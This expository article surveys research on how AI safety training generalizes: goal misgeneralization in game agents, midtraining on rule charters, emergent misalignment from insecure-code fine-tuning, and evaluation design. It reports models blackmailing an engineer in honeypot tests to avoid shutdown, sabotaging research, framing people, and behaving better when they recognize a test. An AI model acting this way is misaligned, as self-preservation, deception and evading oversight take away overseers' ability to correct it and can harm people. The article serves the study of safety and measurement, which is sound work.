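Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by regret, the gap between the best possible reward on a level and the reward the agent gets. An agent with the wrong goal has high regret on distinguishing levels, so the method selects them more often. In most of the experiments, this prevented the agent from learning the wrong goal at shares of distinguishing levels where ordinary training failed. The strongest version worked at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000, but it used an exact calculation of the best possible reward. With an estimate instead, it did worse than ordinary training on the game with keys and chests.

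### Two goals that fit the same examples

Baines and colleagues built a counterpart to CoinRun for language models. The model assigns crews to trading voyages in an invented world, either by following a charter of rules that never mentions money or by choosing the cheapest crew. The researchers first trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens (word fragments) of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. This stage, between general pretraining and the final fine-tuning, is called midtraining. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,192 assignments for which both methods give the same answer.

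On new assignments where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the team repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favor the cheapest crew, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. The reverse experiment had a weaker effect. After midtraining on documents about profit, making 2% of the examples favor the charter reduced profit-seeking choices from 92% to 46%.

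A small share of examples that distinguished the intended goal from the alternative taught the intended goal in CoinRun but overrode it here. The other 98% fit both goals equally well, so they did not favor either.

Ordinary conversation didn't reveal the change. The model that followed the charter and the one that mostly ignored it knew the charter's rules about equally well and endorsed them at about the same rate, so both would have passed a safety test consisting of questions about values.

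The same study tested rules that the midtraining documents covered but the fine-tuning examples did not demonstrate. The charter has seven clauses, and the fine-tuning examples in this part of the experiment demonstrated five. Models learned those five fully, with or without midtraining on the charter. On the other two, midtraining raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a smaller model. The gain was smaller when the documents described the two clauses without worked examples. In a second setting, an invented dialect of Python, compliance with undemonstrated rules fell during fine-tuning.

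These are simple fictional tasks, and most of the results come from a single training run per condition. Baines and colleagues also expect AI companies to have better methods than the public ones used in these experiments. Still, the experiments show how a model can handle every demonstrated rule correctly and remain unreliable on a rule that was not demonstrated.

A model's earlier training also affects what it learns from fine-tuning examples. Anthropic gave models different documents about the values behind a set of preferences, then fine-tuned them on identical examples about cheese. Afterward, the models expressed different values on subjects the examples never mentioned, such as art and transportation. Two models whose fine-tuning data has the same coverage can therefore generalize differently.

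### Safety training close to the test and further from it

The most detailed published comparison for a commercial language model comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who work on Claude. Tests in 2025 showed that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Other scenarios gave models a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Such tests are called honeypots because they tempt a model to misbehave.

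Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations with users, but in the honeypot scenarios the model could send emails and use other tools on its own. Kutasov and colleagues attribute most of the misbehavior to this difference. They suggest that where safety training is thin, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, which includes plenty of science fiction about dangerous AI. In line with this, Claude misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a different name, and less often after training on new stories about well-behaved AI systems.

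The team then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured its average rate of misbehavior on three honeypots.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 0 | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, with responses that avoid the bait | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, with responses that also discuss ethical reasons | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
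| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In the last dataset, the user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice. This dataset resembles the test much less, yet training on it worked as well as training on 28 times as much data made to resemble the test. The model trained on it also scored better on a broader automated assessment of its behavior, where training on honeypots had brought no general improvement.

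Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on the synthetic honeypots, had a blackmail rate close to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker than the controlled one. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it removes the warning sign without removing much of the problem. This is the same concern as domain contamination in tests of CLIP, raised here by the model's own developers.

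The table also contains a result that coverage doesn't explain. About 10,000 examples of correct behavior in very similar scenarios reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. By contrast, when Mayilvahanan and colleagues added renditions to CLIP's training photographs, accuracy on renditions recovered completely. For Claude, the content of the responses mattered more than how similar the scenarios were. In the final step of making the advice dataset, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character and values it wants the model to have. Without that step, misbehavior was 19%, no better than with the plain honeypot data. The success of the advice data is therefore not evidence that distant data are better in themselves.

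The distance between the advice data and the test is also debatable. Their formats differ, since in the advice data the model neither acts nor has anything at stake. But the advice conversations and the honeypots both raise the moral question of whether to break norms or evade oversight to reach a reasonable goal. Whether training covered the test depends on whether one groups situations by format or by moral question. Similarly, sketches are a new domain for a model trained on paintings only if one treats the two styles as separate.

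Other training data were further from the test by either standard. Training one model on fictional stories and documents about the constitution reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although many of the stories were about ordinary situations, such as a difficult conversation. Adding tools to chat-based training also helped somewhat, even though the model never needed to use them.

OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) also found that rewarding beneficial behavior in realistic scenarios improved results on dozens of benchmarks, including in domains outside the training data. The evidence for midtraining is more mixed. According to Baines and colleagues' summary, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects tended to disappear when the model was later trained to reason,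 and that there was no clear improvement on more realistic tests.

### When narrow training spreads

A little bad training data about one subject can make a model behave badly in situations that the training did not cover. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Betley and others discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025 when they fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming.

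The effect also occurs outside code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports it with a variety of synthetic datasets, with reinforcement learning, and in models that had received no safety training. The paper also identifies patterns of internal activity that correspond to misaligned personas. The pattern for a toxic persona controlled the misaligned behavior most strongly and could be used to predict which models would show it.

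Coverage may still play a part, but earlier, during pretraining. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text connected with such features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Pretraining may therefore have taught the model how a villain talks, and fine-tuning on bad code may only have made the model more likely to talk that way.

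This account is consistent with how language models differ from CLIP. A model trained on photographs lacks much of the ability to recognize drawings and has to train on drawings to gain it. A language model can already produce both harmful and harmless answers, so a little training can change which kind it gives on many subjects. If the account is right, the coverage of the training data would limit a model's abilities more than its tendencies.

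But the account could explain almost any result if a behavior counts as covered once something like it appears on the web. In a more demanding test, Vetter and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the villain stories themselves. This did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, whereas fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs derived from the same stories did. The form of the training data evidently matters, so finding related text isn't enough to predict what a model will learn from it.

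Similarity to the training data still helps predict where the misbehavior appears. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard test questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. When the team added an instruction to the same questions to format the answer as a Python string, 22.3% of the answers were misaligned with only 20% insecure code in the mixture.

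Another of their datasets contained recipes that were poisonous only if they included fish. The model trained on it gave no misaligned answers when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip.

These results also suggest that fine-tuning a misaligned model on harmless examples may not fully remove the misalignment. Wang and colleagues restored good behavior with a few hundred such examples. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless examples, after which it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the Python instruction, however, about 0.4% of its answers were still misaligned, ten times the rate without it.

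Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, measured similarity inside the model. Let a be the model's internal activity at the end of a test prompt before fine-tuning, μ the average over the training prompts, and P the projection onto the main directions in which the training prompts differ from one another. The overlap between a test prompt and the training prompts is then

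‖P(a − μ)‖ / ‖a − μ‖.

Fine-tuning changed the model's internal activity in similar directions on training prompts and overlapping test prompts. At a middle layer, overlap explained about 84% of the variance in how similar the changes were, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. At the last layer, overlap explained only 26%. Overlap predicts how the model's internal activity shifts, which is not the same as how harmful its answers become.

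Emergent misalignment therefore rules out the strict view that training affects behavior only in the situations it covers. It is compatible with a weaker view, in which training also affects behavior in other situations, but more so in those that resemble the training data.

### Differences between naming pictures and pursuing goals

A picture of a violin has one correct name, and a model that gets it wrong has usually failed to recognize the object. But a good action can serve several goals, so even perfect behavior in training doesn't show which goal the model has learned. Learning the wrong goal can also do more harm than lacking ability because, as Langosco and colleagues point out, an incompetent agent mainly causes accidents, whereas one that competently pursues the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

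An agent also influences which situations it meets. CLIP's answer to one image doesn't affect which image comes next, so researchers can fix the test images in advance. An agent that deletes a file or sends an email changes what it faces afterwards, and a small departure from familiar behavior may lead it into situations that no test included.

A language model can sometimes tell that it is being tested, whereas CLIP cannot when it classifies a sketch. Futurism's *Out of Alignment* quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports that the model recognized many of the company's safety tests as tests. A model that behaves better when it detects a test could do well in a staged situation and badly in a real one that looks almost the same. Training on many staged dilemmas might make this worse by teaching the model to recognize staging.

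Developers can explain to a language model why an action is right. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on responses that gave reasons worked much better than training on responses that were merely correct. CLIP's training has no close equivalent, because a short caption can name a violin but can't teach the model how drawings relate to objects. Safety training might therefore generalize further than image recognition, although Baines and colleagues' results on rules that were not demonstrated in training are a reason for caution.

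An average means less for safety than for classification. Accuracy of 18% on renditions is interesting because chance is so much lower, but nobody would be reassured by a model that behaves well far more often than chance. Even a perfect score leaves room for rare failures. If a model fails with probability p in each of n independent trials and never fails in the test, the largest p that is reasonably compatible with the result, at the usual 95% level, satisfies

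(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or p ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. This estimate holds only if the uses resemble the trials.

Finally, the evidence about CLIP comes from removing a domain and retraining from scratch. Nobody has sorted a leading language model's pretraining data by moral situation and trained a second model without one of those situations. Even the sorting would be difficult. Annotators agreed fairly well on whether an image was a photograph or a rendition, but it is much less obvious which texts belong to a domain such as "opportunities to deceive an overseer".

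### Measuring distance and holding out situations

Developers could start by reporting how much each safety test differs from the training data. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) does this for a method that trains models to handle harmful requests. It measures how well a classifier can distinguish test prompts from training prompts. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random test prompt as more test-like than a random training prompt. It was between 0.964 and 0.998 on the three test sets, but 0.503, practically chance, when the classifier had to distinguish two groups of training prompts.

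The study also labeled each prompt by type of harm. Types that each made up less than 5% of the training data accounted for 39% of the test prompts. The method reduced harmful responses from 29.7% to 7.5% on these types and from 16.5% to 4.4% on the others, a reduction of about three-quarters in both cases.

The breakdown by type is the more useful of the two measures, because a classifier may separate prompts by wording alone. But it shows that the rare types did appear in training. Malware and cyberattacks made up 2.1% of the training prompts, and in CoinRun a 2% share was enough to change what the agent learned. The result is therefore good evidence about types of request with little training coverage, but it provides no evidence about types with none.

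To test those, developers have to hold out whole kinds of situation. Removing only close copies of the test prompts would repeat the weakness of the first pruning experiment on CLIP, which left millions of other drawings in the training data. A better design would train two models on equally large datasets and give both the same test. Only one dataset would include, for example, cases in which the model could evade oversight. The design should also keep the quality of the responses equal, since response quality alone accounted for most of the improvement in Claude.

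Held-out situations also need to stay unlike later training data, because they no longer measure generalization once developers see a model fail on them and train it on similar cases. Kutasov and colleagues chose the honeypots as their main measure partly because these were unlike the rest of the training data, and training on synthetic honeypots removed that advantage.

When developers suspect bad examples in the training data, they should test the model on prompts similar to those examples as well as on prompts unlike them. Dubiński and colleagues used a formatting instruction to find misbehavior that the standard questions almost entirely missed. Tests on dissimilar prompts can show whether good behavior spreads, but they may miss bad behavior that depends on a cue.

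Some situations can't be rehearsed. For example, a developer can stage an opportunity for a model to disable its own oversight but can't safely give it a real one, and the model may respond to the difference between the two. In the maze experiments, choosing levels by regret helped only if some levels distinguished the right goal from a wrong one, or if the method could create such levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that developers can train in these levels once they find them, and that the reward there is reliable. If the right goal and a wrong one would produce the same behavior in every situation available before release, good behavior in those situations can't show which goal the model has learned.

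Tests on many different held-out situations would still help, because a model that fails several of them is unlikely to do well on the one that matters. Success is harder to interpret, because success in one unfamiliar situation may be weak evidence of success in another. CLIP models trained on photographs, for example, did far better on paintings than on quick drawings. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention research on agents that detect unfamiliar situations and ask an expert what to do. Such agents would reduce the need to predict behavior in advance, but only if their detection also works in situations they have never met.
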